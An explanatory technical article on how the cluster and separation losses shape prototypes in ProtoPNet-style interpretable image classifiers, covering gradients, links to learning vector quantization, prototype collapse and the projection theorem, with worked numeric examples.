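# Cluster and separation losses in prototype-based neural networks

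## How a prototype network classifies an image, and where the two losses enter

Prototype-based neural networks classify an image by comparing parts of it with a stored set of typical parts, called prototypes. A bird classifier might store one prototype for the head of a cardinal and another for the striped wing of a warbler, and it scores a photograph by how closely some region of it matches each prototype. Each prototype is stored as a vector (a list of numbers) and corresponds to part of a real training photograph, so a person can view that part beside the matching region of the new image and judge how similar they are.

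The network learns its prototypes during training by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the network is from what its designers want. Two terms of this loss act directly on the prototypes. The cluster loss pulls each training image towards a prototype of its own class, and the separation loss pushes it away from the prototypes of all other classes.

In *This Looks Like That*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, the design on which most later work builds. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field, starting from that paper, and collected 53 papers from leading venues, 42 of them on images. They judge that these models are not yet a competitive alternative to explaining ordinary networks after the fact, and that the main open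 problem is the quality and number of the learned prototypes.

The standard benchmark is CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, mostly North American. The usual split, as TensorFlow lists it, has 5,994 training and 5,794 test images, or about 30 training photographs per species. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, roughly doubled the number of images per species in an older collection and had crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk filter the images and annotations. Each photograph comes with 15 part locations, 312 yes-or-no attributes and a bounding box around the bird. ProtoPNet needs only the species label for training, though Chen and colleagues used the bounding boxes to crop the photographs in their main experiments. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that it overlaps with ImageNet, the large image collection on which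 most of these networks are first trained. A network may therefore have already seen some of the test photographs, which could slightly inflate its measured accuracy.

Chen and colleagues also tested ProtoPNet on Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models. Recent results on this dataset are hard to compare with theirs. According to the *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (2026), the original dataset is no longer available, and the public copy on Kaggle has documented labelling errors.

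### From photograph to class score

ProtoPNet takes a bird photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, and its backbone, a convolutional network, turns it into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors. Chen and colleagues used VGG, ResNet and DenseNet backbones pretrained on ImageNet and added two small layers on top. Each of the 49 grid cells, called a patch, corresponds by position to a square of 32 × 32 pixels in the photograph and holds a vector of *D* numbers, where *D* is 128, 256 or 512. The last added layer maps each number to a value between 0 and 1.

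A prototype is a vector of the same length *D*, so it lies in the same latent space as the patches and the network can subtract one from the other. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for every class, which makes 2,000 for the 200 bird species. For a patch **z** and a prototype **p**, the network computes the squared distance

$$d = \|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}\|_2^2 = \sum_{c=1}^{D}(z_c-p_c)^2 .$$

In words: subtract the two vectors number by number, square each difference, and add up the squares. Identical vectors have distance 0. The network then converts the distance into a similarity score,

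$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\varepsilon},$$

where ε is a small positive constant that keeps the denominator above zero. The score is highest when *d* is 0, where it equals log(1/ε). It drops to about 0.69 at *d* = 1 and approaches zero as the distance grows. Most of the scale thus belongs to very close matches: a score of 2.5 means a squared distance of about 0.09, while a score of 6.5 takes one of 0.0015 or less.

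Every prototype gets 49 scores this way, one for each patch. The scores can be enlarged to the size of the photograph to form a heat map of where the match is strong. Only the highest score goes on to the next step, so a prototype's similarity score measures how well the best patch matches, wherever it is in the picture. In Chen and colleagues' example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the highest score is 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

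For each class, the last layer computes a weighted sum of all 2,000 similarity scores, with no constant term. The softmax function then converts these 200 sums into probabilities.

The final step uses only multiplication and addition, so it can be written out as a scoring sheet. Chen and colleagues print part of one for a test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, with the evidence for the correct species next to the evidence for a similar one, the red-cockaded woodpecker. Each product below is a similarity score times its weight, and the row for the remaining prototypes is calculated by subtraction.

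| Prototype | Red-bellied woodpecker | Red-cockaded woodpecker |
|---|---|---|
| First shown | 6.499 × 1.180 = 7.669 | 2.452 × 1.046 = 2.565 |
| Second shown | 4.392 × 1.127 = 4.950 | 2.125 × 1.091 = 2.318 |
| Third shown | 3.890 × 1.108 = 4.310 | 1.945 × 1.069 = 2.079 |
| All others together | 15.807 | 9.924 |
| Class total | 32.736 | 16.886 |

For the red-bellied woodpecker, the score of 6.499 comes from matching the bird's head to a prototypical head, and the score of 4.392 comes from matching its wing to a prototypical wing. The weights differ little, so the totals depend almost entirely on the similarity scores. Softmax converts the lead of almost 16 points into odds of more than seven million to one between these two species. The three printed rows supply only about half of the winning total, so someone who finds those three comparisons convincing has still checked only about half of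 the decision.

### Why the comparison belongs to the computation

Most methods for explaining image classifiers fit an explanation to a network that has already been trained. A saliency map, for example, highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the ProtoPNet paper, argues against this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). A separate explanation that matched the network everywhere would be equivalent to it, so the original network would be unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and the user can't know which. Even an accurate explanation can leave out too much. A saliency map shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a husky, one as evidence for "Siberian husky" and one as evidence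 for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to prototypes found by searching for the image patches that most strongly activate a filter in an ordinary network. These prototypes play no part in the network's calculation, so an explanation built on them may not be faithful to the decision. In ProtoPNet, by contrast, the class total is the sum of the comparisons shown in the explanation. *This Looks Better than That* (2024), which brings many later designs into a common framework called ProtoPNeXt, describes this as the method's main appeal, because anyone can audit each part of the reasoning as a visible comparison followed by a product and a sum.

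The drop in accuracy was modest from the start. On cropped bird photographs, Chen and colleagues found that ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network with the same backbone (78.0% against 81.5% with ResNet-152). With VGG-19 it was more accurate, at 78.0% against 75.1%.

The arithmetic can be inspected from the patch vectors onwards, but the backbone that produces those vectors is as opaque as any other deep network. As Elhadri and colleagues point out, a match does not show whether shape, colour or texture made the two parts similar. If the backbone placed a wing and a twig close together in latent space, the explanation would list a high similarity between them, which would be true to the computation but useless to a birdwatcher. Whether the explanations are useful therefore depends on how training arranges the latent space, and ProtoPNet relies on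 the cluster and separation losses for much of that arrangement.

### Training in three stages

In the first stage, training adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together by stochastic gradient descent, a procedure of many small corrections, each based on a few images. The last layer stays fixed. Its weight is 1 between a prototype and the prototype's own class, and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. The quantity to minimise is

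$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CrsEnt}_i+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{Clst}+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{Sep}.$$

CrsEnt is the cross-entropy loss, the standard penalty for giving the correct class a low probability, averaged over the *n* training images. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the cluster loss and the separation loss, respectively. The main hyperparameter search in the *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* centred on weights of magnitude 0.8 for the cluster loss and 0.08 for the separation loss.

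Both losses start from the squared distance between a prototype and the nearest patch of an image:

$$d_{ij}=\min_{\mathbf{z}\in F_i}\;\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}_j\|_2^2 .$$

Here *i* numbers the training images and *j* the prototypes. *F*ᵢ is the set of 49 patch vectors that the backbone produces from image *i*, **z** stands for any one of them, and **p**ⱼ is the *j*-th prototype. The symbol "min" means "take the smallest". With this shorthand, the cluster loss is

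$$\mathrm{Clst}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{j\in C_i}\,d_{ij},$$

where *C*ᵢ is the set of ten prototypes that belong to the correct class of image *i*. Read aloud, the formula runs: for each training image, measure the squared distance from every patch to every prototype of the correct class, keep the smallest, and average these smallest distances over all images.

The separation loss differs in two symbols:

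$$\mathrm{Sep}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{j\notin C_i}\,d_{ij}.$$

The sign ∉ means "not in", so the search now runs over the 1,990 prototypes of the other 199 species. Training minimizes the total, so the minus sign in front makes it favor larger distances to these prototypes. If the nearest one lies at a squared distance of 0.8 from some patch of an image, the image contributes −0.8 to the sum. If that distance shrinks to 0.5, the contribution rises to −0.5, which training counteracts. Chen and colleagues introduced this term, and earlier prototype networks had no equivalent.

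Separation is a stricter condition than clustering, although the two formulas look like mirror images. A low cluster loss requires only that one patch of an image lie near one prototype of its class. The other 48 patches and the other nine prototypes can be anywhere. Separation requires even the nearest prototype of another class to be far away, so every patch of the image must be far from every prototype of every other class. For a bird photograph, that condition covers 97,510 distances, including those from patches of sky, water and leaves that many species share.

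The cross-entropy loss also helps separate prototypes from patches of other classes. Suppose a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker contains a patch that scores 4 against a red-cockaded prototype. With the last layer fixed as above, that match adds 4 points to the red-cockaded total and takes 2 points from every other class, including the correct one. The correct species loses 6 points of its lead over the red-cockaded woodpecker, and the cross-entropy loss goes up. Chen and colleagues intended both the negative weights and the separation loss to make prototypes characteristic of a single class. Well-separated prototypes in a trained network therefore don't prove that the separation loss separated them. Measuring its effect requires training the network with and without it.

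Projection is the second stage. Up to this point a prototype is a free vector that need not coincide with any part of any photograph. Projection replaces it with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its class, which for a bird species means a choice among some 1,500 patches:

$$\mathbf{p}_j^{\text{new}}=\underset{\mathbf{z}\in\mathcal{Z}_j}{\arg\min}\;\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}_j\|_2 .$$

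The set 𝒵ⱼ contains all patches of all training images of the prototype's class, and "arg min" selects the patch with the smallest distance to the prototype. After this step, each prototype can be shown as a picture. Chen and colleagues make this picture by computing the prototype's heat map on the source photograph and cutting out the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 5% of values. Replacing a prototype can change the network's predictions if the prototype moves far, and a low cluster loss is supposed to keep the move short.

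The third stage refits the last layer while the backbone and the prototypes stay fixed. It minimises the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the absolute size of every weight between a prototype and a class other than its own, which drives those weights from −0.5 towards zero. The problem is convex, so the procedure cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution. Chen and colleagues wanted to remove the negative weights because these allow reasoning by elimination, in which the network assigns a bird to one species because the bird lacks the marks of another. The weights slightly above 1 on the woodpecker's scoring sheet also come from this refitting. The original procedure only penalises negative weights, although Elhadri and colleagues describe the last-layer weights as constrained to be positive.

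The third stage uses neither the cluster loss nor the separation loss, but training usually returns to them. The 2026 appendix gives a schedule for most designs of this family. It starts with a warm-up phase that trains only the added layers and the prototypes, followed by joint training of the backbone and prototypes, and then projection. The schedule then repeats last-layer refitting, joint training and projection until the results stop improving, and ends with one more refit. Each round of joint training moves the prototypes away from the real patches that projection had matched them to, and the next projection matches them to real patches again, possibly from different photographs.

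## What the two losses do to each prototype: the mathematics

During the first stage of training, stochastic gradient descent updates the network by taking small steps opposite to the gradient of the loss, the vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The gradients of the cluster and separation losses therefore determine how far and in which direction each training image moves each prototype. The formulas below use ProtoPNet's original squared distance, although many later versions use cosine similarity.

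### One pull and one push per image

For a training image, let **z**⁺ and **p**⁺ be the closest pair that combines one of its patches with a prototype of its own class. Let **z**⁻ and **p**⁻ be the closest pair that combines one of its patches with a prototype of any other class. The image contributes ‖**z**⁺ − **p**⁺‖² to the cluster loss and −‖**z**⁻ − **p**⁻‖² to the separation loss. Differentiating these terms and reversing the sign gives the two steps, up to the learning rate and the factor 1/*n*:

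$$\Delta\mathbf{p}^{+}=2\lambda_1(\mathbf{z}^{+}-\mathbf{p}^{+}),\qquad \Delta\mathbf{p}^{-}=-2\lambda_2(\mathbf{z}^{-}-\mathbf{p}^{-}).$$

The closest own-class prototype moves directly towards its nearest patch, and the closest other-class prototype moves directly away from its nearest patch. The other distances do not affect the gradient, because a small change in them changes neither minimum. For each bird photograph, these losses therefore move only 2 of the 2,000 prototypes.

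The patches receive equal and opposite steps, with **z**⁺ moving towards **p**⁺ and **z**⁻ moving away from **p**⁻. However, the network can move a patch only by changing the backbone's weights, which also produce every other patch in every image.

A latent space with two dimensions is enough to see this at work. Suppose class A has the prototypes **a**₁ = (0.2, 0.8) and **a**₂ = (0.8, 0.8), and class B has the single prototype **b** = (0.5, 0.2). An image of class A has two patches, **z**₁ = (0.3, 0.7) and **z**₂ = (0.6, 0.3). The squared distances are:

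| | **a**₁ (class A) | **a**₂ (class A) | **b** (class B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **z**₁ | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| **z**₂ | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

The smallest entry in the two class A columns is 0.02, so Clst = 0.02. The smallest entry in the class B column is also 0.02, so Sep = −0.02.

The steps also depend on the loss weights, here the usual 0.8 for the cluster loss and 0.08 for the separation loss. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) lists both weights for a variant of ProtoPNet with a slightly different cluster term, and *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) centers its search for the separation weight on 0.08. With these weights, the pull on **a**₁ is 2 × 0.8 × (0.1, −0.1) = (0.16, −0.16), and the push on **b** is −2 × 0.08 × (0.1, 0.1) = (−0.016, −0.016). The pull is ten times as strong as the push. At a learning rate of 0.1, **a**₁ moves to (0.216, 0.784), **b** moves to (0.4984,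 0.1984), and **a**₂ does not move.

The ratio is exactly ten only because the two distances are equal. Each step has length 2λ√*d*, where *d* is the squared distance, so the pull exceeds the push by a factor of 10√(*d*⁺/*d*⁻). The pull and push are equal when *d*⁻ is a hundred times *d*⁺, so an image very close to one of its own prototypes can push harder than it pulls.

The same formula implies that the separation loss pushes harder as distance grows. The push is therefore weakest when a prototype of the wrong class is close to a patch, which is where a designer would want it strongest. If the two coincide exactly, the separation loss is at its highest possible value for that image, but its gradient is zero, so neither the prototype nor the patch moves.

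### What the cross-entropy loss already does

The cross-entropy loss also acts on the prototypes, through their similarity scores. Let π be the network's probability for the image's correct class, and π_r its probability for some wrong class *r*. With the last layer's weights fixed at 1 and −0.5, differentiating the loss shows that it falls at a rate of 1.5(1 − π) per unit of similarity to a prototype of the correct class, and rises at a rate of 1.5π_r per unit of similarity to a prototype of class *r*. Every prototype has a similarity score for every image, so it receives a gradient from every image, through the patch that matches it best.

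In the two-dimensional example, the similarity scores are 3.93 for **a**₁, 1.58 for **a**₂ and 3.93 for **b**, if the tiny constant ε is ignored. The class totals come to 3.54 for A and 1.18 for B, which softmax turns into a probability of 91.4% for class A. The forces on the three prototypes, with the usual loss weights included, are then:

| Prototype | Cross-entropy loss | Cluster loss | Separation loss |
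|---|---|---|---|
| **a**₁ | 1.78 towards **z**₁ | 0.226 towards **z**₁ | 0 |
| **a**₂ | 0.40 towards **z**₁ | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 1.78 away from **z**₂ | 0 | 0.023 away from **z**₂ |

The cross-entropy loss pulls **a**₁ about eight times as hard as the cluster loss does, and it also acts on **a**₂, which the other two losses do not affect. It accounts for almost 99% of the push on **b**, so on this evidence the separation loss looks nearly redundant.

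That changes as the network becomes more confident, because the cross-entropy forces shrink with the probability of error. If the distances stay the same, the cluster loss becomes the stronger pull on **a**₁ once the probability of class A passes 98.9%, and the separation loss becomes the stronger push on **b** at about 99.9%. Networks often exceed these probabilities on their training photographs. Once a network classifies a training photograph as decisively as the red-bellied woodpecker above, with odds in the millions, the cross-entropy loss exerts practically no force. The cluster and separation losses don't depend on the probabilities, so they keep moving prototypes even then.

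Distance weakens the cross-entropy loss as well. The slope of the similarity score is

$$\frac{ds}{dd}=-\frac{1-\varepsilon}{(d+1)(d+\varepsilon)},$$

which falls off roughly as 1/*d*² at large distances. Multiplying it by 2√*d*, the rate at which the squared distance changes as the prototype moves, gives the force that one unit of pressure on the score exerts on the prototype. The table compares this force with the pull of the cluster loss, both before any weights.

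| Squared distance *d* | Similarity score | Force through the score | Pull of the cluster loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.93 | 13.9 | 0.28 |
| 0.26 | 1.58 | 3.11 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 4.00 |
| 21.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 9.24 |

The squared distance in the last row is the average between two random points in a 128-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A prototype that starts at a random point is likely to begin about that far from any given patch. At that distance, the cluster loss pulls almost 500 times as hard as one unit of pressure on the score. The clearest contribution of the cluster loss is to bring together images and prototypes that are too far apart for the similarity score to register.

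The comparison is less favorable to the separation loss. A force that keeps prototypes of different classes apart should be strong at close range and fade once the prototype is far enough away. The cross-entropy loss behaves this way, whereas the separation loss is weak at close range and grows stronger with distance. The separation loss also keeps pushing on images that the network already classifies correctly.

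### The same idea in learning vector quantization

Prototype methods were pulling the nearest prototype of the right class towards an input and pushing the nearest prototype of a wrong class away long before ProtoPNet. Learning vector quantization, a family of methods Teuvo Kohonen developed in the 1980s, stores several reference vectors for each class and assigns an input to the class of the nearest one. When a training input falls within a narrow window around the boundary between two classes, a version named LVQ2.1 simultaneously moves the nearest reference vector of the input's own class towards it and the nearest one of another class away.

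Working at NEC in the mid-1990s, Sato and Yamada, in *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization*, showed that this rule amounts to minimizing a sum of differences,

$$\sum_{\mathbf{x}}\,(d_1-d_2),$$

where **x** runs over the inputs inside the window, *d*₁ is the squared distance to the nearest reference vector of the input's own class, and *d*₂ is the squared distance to the nearest one of any other class. Adding Clst and Sep with equal weights gives the same expression, except that ProtoPNet also takes the minimum over the patches of an image and has no window.

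Chen and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that the separation cost was new and that earlier work on prototype learning had not explored it. They cited two earlier works for comparison, a bird classifier with whole-image prototypes and the network of Li and colleagues described below. The statement is too broad as it stands, because LVQ2.1 had used such a push for decades. Nor was the push new to deep networks. In May 2018, a month before ProtoPNet first appeared, *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning* (2018) trained a convolutional network with the loss

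$$\big[d(\text{nearest own prototype})-d(\text{nearest rival prototype})\big]_+ ,$$

where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. What ProtoPNet did contribute was to apply the push to parts of images, and to make it a separate term with its own weight.

The separation loss also lacks the stopping rules of earlier methods. LVQ2.1 updates prototypes only for inputs inside its window. The 2018 loss drops to zero as soon as the right prototype is nearer than the rival, or nearer by a set margin in the stricter version. Without a window or a margin, the separation loss keeps pushing inputs and wrong-class prototypes apart, however distant they already are.

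Sato and Yamada found that the reference vectors of LVQ2.1 drift apart without limit even though the method has a window. Each step in LVQ2.1 is proportional to the distance between the input and the reference vector. If an input is at distance 1 from its own reference vector and distance 2 from the rival, the push on the rival is twice as strong as the pull on its own vector. Once training is under way, most inputs are nearer to their own reference vector, so the push is stronger on average. In a test with two classes in two dimensions and one reference vector for each class, the gap between the two vectors kept growing. On a harder version of the problem, the number of classification errors fell at first and then rose again as the vectors diverged.

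They divided the difference by the sum and minimized a function of (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/(*d*₁ + *d*₂), a ratio that always lies between −1 and 1. For the same input, the pull is now twice as strong as the push, and the vectors converge. On printed Chinese characters from 500 classes, the error rate was 0.05%, against 0.11% for LVQ2.1. With about 6,500 test characters, that is roughly three errors against seven, so the convergence argument supports the method better than the benchmark does.

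ProtoPNet kept the plain difference and reduced the push to a tenth. Whether that is enough depends on how many images push a given prototype and how many pull it. Suppose that *n*⁺ images pull a prototype towards patches whose average is **m**⁺, and that *n*⁻ images of other classes push it away from patches whose average is **m**⁻. If the patches stay put, the same images keep acting on the prototype, and the cross-entropy loss is left out, then the forces balance at

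$$\mathbf{p}=\mathbf{m}^{+}+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,(\mathbf{m}^{+}-\mathbf{m}^{-}),\qquad \rho=\frac{\lambda_2 n^{-}}{\lambda_1 n^{+}}.$$

The prototype settles past the average of its own patches, on the side away from the patches of other classes. With equal numbers of images, ρ is 0.1 and the overshoot is one ninth of the gap between the two averages. As ρ approaches 1, the overshoot grows without limit. When ρ is 1 or more, there is no resting point, and the prototype keeps moving until enough of the images that push it are nearer to another wrong-class prototype.

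For the bird photographs, ρ can reach 1 only if at least ten times as many images push a prototype as pull it. If all 30 or so training photographs of a species pull the same prototype, then at least 300 of the nearly 6,000 photographs of other species have to push it. That is unlikely for a prototype that represents a distinctive head, but quite possible for one that represents sky or water. The separation loss may therefore be useful for driving prototypes away from backgrounds that many species share, though it evidently doesn't always succeed. Chen and colleagues found finished prototypes whose nearest training patches came from several classes and usually showed background, and they removed these prototypes in a separate pruning step.

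The only built-in limit on the push is the sigmoid function in the last added layer, which keeps each of the *D* numbers in a patch vector between 0 and 1. Patches therefore lie in a unit cube, where the squared distance between two points is at most *D*. With *D* = 128 and a weight of 0.08, a prototype inside the cube can lower the total loss by at most about 10. This limit is loose, since a network that gives all 200 species the same probability has a cross-entropy loss of only 5.3. The sigmoid also doesn't apply to prototypes, and no term in the loss keeps them inside the cube between projections.

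### A requirement that ProtoPNet dropped

The cluster loss has a more direct ancestor in a network by Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*. Three of its four authors also worked on ProtoPNet. Their prototypes stand for whole images, and a decoder, a second network that turns latent vectors back into pictures, makes them visible. Two terms of the training loss shape the prototypes:

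$$R_1=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i\|\mathbf{p}_j-\mathbf{z}_i\|_2^2,\qquad R_2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j\|\mathbf{z}_i-\mathbf{p}_j\|_2^2 .$$

Here **z**ᵢ is the latent vector of training image *i*, and *m* is the number of prototypes. The two formulas differ in the order of the sum and the minimum. *R*₁ sums over prototypes and penalizes any that lie far from every image, while *R*₂ sums over images and penalizes any that lie far from every prototype. *R*₂ becomes the cluster loss if it is restricted to prototypes of the image's own class and the minimum is also taken over patches.

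This earlier network had no separation loss and did not assign prototypes to classes in advance. Trained on handwritten digits with 15 prototypes, it learned two that look like a 3 and three that look like a 6, apparently for different styles of writing. One that looks like a 2 also served as evidence for 7 and 8. ProtoPNet's fixed assignment and separation loss both discourage classes from sharing a prototype in this way.

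Li and colleagues tested their two terms on computer-drawn cars seen from 11 angles, with 11 prototypes. Without *R*₁, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. Without *R*₂, the prototypes did not cover the whole range of angles, and some were similar to each other. The evidence is pictures from one dataset, judged by eye, but it is consistent with the formulas.

ProtoPNet has no counterpart to *R*₁ in its loss. Projection has part of the same effect, but only after the gradient steps. During those steps, the cluster loss does not attract a prototype that is never the nearest one, and it makes a prototype that has been nearest once more likely to be nearest again. In the example, **a**₂ is never the nearest, and the first step increases its disadvantage. If the patch **z**₁ could move freely, one step at a learning rate of 0.1 would shrink its squared distance to **a**₁ from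 0.02 to 0.009, while its squared distance to **a**₂ would grow from 0.26 to 0.27.

Alba and López-Rubio (2026), in *From Latent Space to Training Data*, proved a related result for a toy network with one-dimensional inputs between 0 and 1. Their coverage loss adds up the squared distance from each input to its nearest prototype, which is the cluster loss without classes or patches. If a prototype lies outside the range of the inputs, moving it further out never lowers this loss. The loss rises if the prototype is the nearest one to some input and otherwise stays the same. The same argument works in any number of dimensions as long as the inputs stay fixed and the prototype moves directly away from them. However, the loss does nothing to bring back a prototype that is not nearest to any input. In a typical run with 100 inputs and 100 prototypes, about half the prototypes ended up outside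 the range even with the coverage loss on.

Repulsion did more damage in the same 480 training runs. One penalty discouraged several hidden units from responding strongly to the same input. In every setting with 30 or more inputs, it drove all the prototypes out of the range, even when combined with the coverage loss. A second penalty pushed prototypes away from one another and had mixed effects. Both penalties fall to zero when the prototypes are far enough apart, so a network can satisfy them by moving prototypes away from the data. ProtoPNet's separation loss acts between prototypes and patches of other classes, so these results do not apply to it directly. However, moving prototypes away from the data can also reduce this loss, which keeps falling as the distance grows instead of levelling off at zero.

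### Nothing in the loss asks for variety

The cross-entropy loss still moves unused prototypes, but it does not direct them towards patches that no other prototype represents. In the example, it pulls **a**₂ towards **z**₁, which **a**₁ already represents, because **z**₁ is slightly closer to **a**₂ than **z**₂ is. If this continues, both prototypes of class A end up representing the same part of the image.

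No term of the original loss penalizes that outcome. Ten identical prototypes give the same cluster and separation losses as one, because each loss uses only the smallest distance, which copies don't change. The cross-entropy loss can even favor copies. Suppose that photographs of some species score 4 against a prototype of the head and 2 against a prototype of the wing, and that both parts are equally rare in other species. With the last-layer weights fixed at 1, five heads and five wings add up to 30 points, while ten heads add up to 40. *Improving Prototypical Parts Abstraction for Case-Based Reasoning Explanations* (2024), which adapts the method to recognizing types of kidney stone, also criticizes the lack of a term that prevents collapse, since without one some classes can lose the variety present in their training images. The backbone can add to the problem through neural collapse,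 the tendency of a trained classifier to map all images of a class to nearly the same features. Several later designs add loss terms that reward variety.

*DDCL* (Cirrincione, 2026) proves that prototypes that have merged never separate again under one of the losses it analyzes for clustering without labels. Each data point **z** belongs to all prototypes, to different degrees *q*ⱼ that add up to 1 and are larger for nearer prototypes. The loss is the squared distance between the point and the weighted average of the prototypes, ‖**z** − Σ*q*ⱼ**p**ⱼ‖². Two prototypes that coincide are equally far from every point, so they have equal degrees and identical gradients, and they take the same step each time.

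Cirrincione also argued that a second loss, Σ*q*ⱼ‖**z** − **p**ⱼ‖², does separate merged prototypes. This argument has a sign error, because it treats the gradient as the direction of movement, while gradient descent moves prototypes the opposite way. The second loss equals the first plus the weighted variance of the prototypes, and minimizing that variance brings prototypes together. With the degrees held fixed, two prototypes that lie slightly apart around a common center move closer to each other. By Cirrincione's own analysis, the separating force also vanishes as the degrees harden, meaning that each point comes to belong entirely to its nearest prototype. The cluster loss is this hard case, so the force would be absent from it even if the sign were correct.

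The first result also holds for ProtoPNet's cross-entropy loss, which uses labels. If two prototypes of the same class coincide, they match the same patch of every image, get the same score and have the same last-layer weights. Their gradients are therefore equal, so the cross-entropy loss alone will never separate them.

The cluster loss behaves differently because its minimum selects only the nearest prototype for each image. At an exact tie the minimum has no well-defined gradient, and the software either assigns the gradient to one of the two prototypes or divides it between them. Once the prototypes differ even slightly, each image pulls only the nearer one. For example, two prototypes might start at 0.50 and 0.51 on a line, with the nearest patch at 0.4 in half of the images and at 0.6 in the other half. The first group pulls the prototype at 0.50 down to 0.4, and the second pulls the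 one at 0.51 up to 0.6. The cluster loss can therefore split near-duplicates, but only as far as the patches are spread out. If all the nearest patches lie at 0.6, the prototype at 0.51 moves there and the other stays where it is. Even if the patches differ, they may show the same head in two poses, in which case both prototypes still represent the same part of the bird.

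## Replacing prototypes with real image patches: what the losses guarantee

After the first stage of training, each prototype is a point in latent space that doesn't correspond to a patch of any photograph. The network could still score how similar a new bird photograph is to that prototype, but the prototype could only be illustrated with a nearby patch. The score would measure the distance to the prototype rather than to the patch shown, so nobody could tell how much of the score that patch accounts for. Projection removes this discrepancy by setting each prototype equal to the latent vector of a training patch. Each score then compares a patch of the new photograph with a patch of a training photograph, and a person can look at both.

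*ProtoEEGNet* (2023), which adapts the method to detecting epileptic discharges in brain-wave recordings, gives a second reason for projection, which is that it keeps prototypes out of parts of latent space unconnected to the training data. This is a real risk because the separation loss can push prototypes outward without limit. The original ProtoPNet projected only after 10, 20 and 30 passes through the training images, and its prototypes moved freely in between.

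The search for a replacement patch covers fewer images than the cluster loss does. Chen and colleagues enlarged the training set from about 30 to about 1,200 images per species by rotating, skewing, distorting and mirroring the photographs. Projection uses only the original photographs, according to the instructions for their code (Chen, Li and colleagues, *ProtoPNet*). A prototype that training has drawn towards a patch in a rotated copy may therefore have to move further to reach a patch in an original photograph.

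### Why a short move can matter

Projection moves the prototypes after training has adjusted the rest of the network to their old positions. The similarity score changes fastest at short distances, so even a small move can lower it substantially. If a prototype lies at distance 0.1 from a patch of a test image, the squared distance is 0.01 and the score is 4.62. Moving the prototype another 0.1 directly away raises the squared distance to 0.04 and lowers the score to 3.26, a loss of 1.36 points. The same move starting from distance 1 lowers the score by only 0.09 points. If ten prototypes of a class each lost 1.36 points, the class would lose almost 14 points, while prototypes of another class might move closer to the image and gain points.

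Chen and colleagues addressed this worry with a theorem, numbered 2.1 in their paper. It concerns a single image that the network classifies correctly before projection. For each prototype, let **b** be its position before projection, **a** its position afterwards, and **z** the patch of the image nearest to **b**. The theorem assumes that some number δ between 0 and 1 satisfies all of these conditions:

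- For every prototype, **z** is still the nearest patch of the image after projection.
- Every prototype of a wrong class moves only a small fraction of its distance to the image: ‖**a** − **b**‖ ≤ θ‖**z** − **b**‖ − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ).
- Every prototype of the correct class also moves only a fraction of its distance to the image, ‖**a** − **b**‖ ≤ (√(1+δ) − 1)‖**z** − **b**‖, and starts close to it, with ‖**z** − **b**‖ ≤ √(1−δ).
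- All classes have the same number of prototypes, *m*′.
- The last layer has weight 1 between a prototype and its own class, and weight 0 between a prototype and any other class.

Under these conditions, the total for the correct class can fall by at most

$$\Delta_{\max}=m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big),$$

and the total for any wrong class can rise by at most the same amount. If the correct class leads the runner-up by at least 2Δmax, projection cannot change the decision.

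The proof follows one score at a time. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, wrote out the same argument for a network that merges similar prototypes of different classes. The change in a prototype's score is the logarithm of

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{a}\|^2+1}{\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{b}\|^2+1}\cdot\frac{\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{b}\|^2+\varepsilon}{\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{a}\|^2+\varepsilon}.$$

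For the correct class, the left fraction is at least 1/(2−δ), because its numerator is at least 1 and the prototype started within √(1−δ) of the image. By the triangle inequality, the new distance is at most √(1+δ) times the old one, so the right fraction is at least 1/(1+δ). The prototype's score therefore falls by at most log((1+δ)(2−δ)), and summing over *m*′ prototypes gives Δmax. For a wrong class, similar steps show that the left fraction is at most 1+δ and the right one at most 2−δ.

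### Which loss supports which condition

Chen and colleagues rely on the cluster loss to keep the move from **b** to **a** short. But the theorem requires a short move for every prototype, and the cluster loss pulls only the prototype nearest to each image. The theorem also requires each of the ten prototypes of the correct class to lie within distance 1 of some patch of the image. If a photograph hides the bird's wing, its cluster loss can be very low because a head prototype matches well, while the wing prototypes are still too far from every patch to meet this condition.

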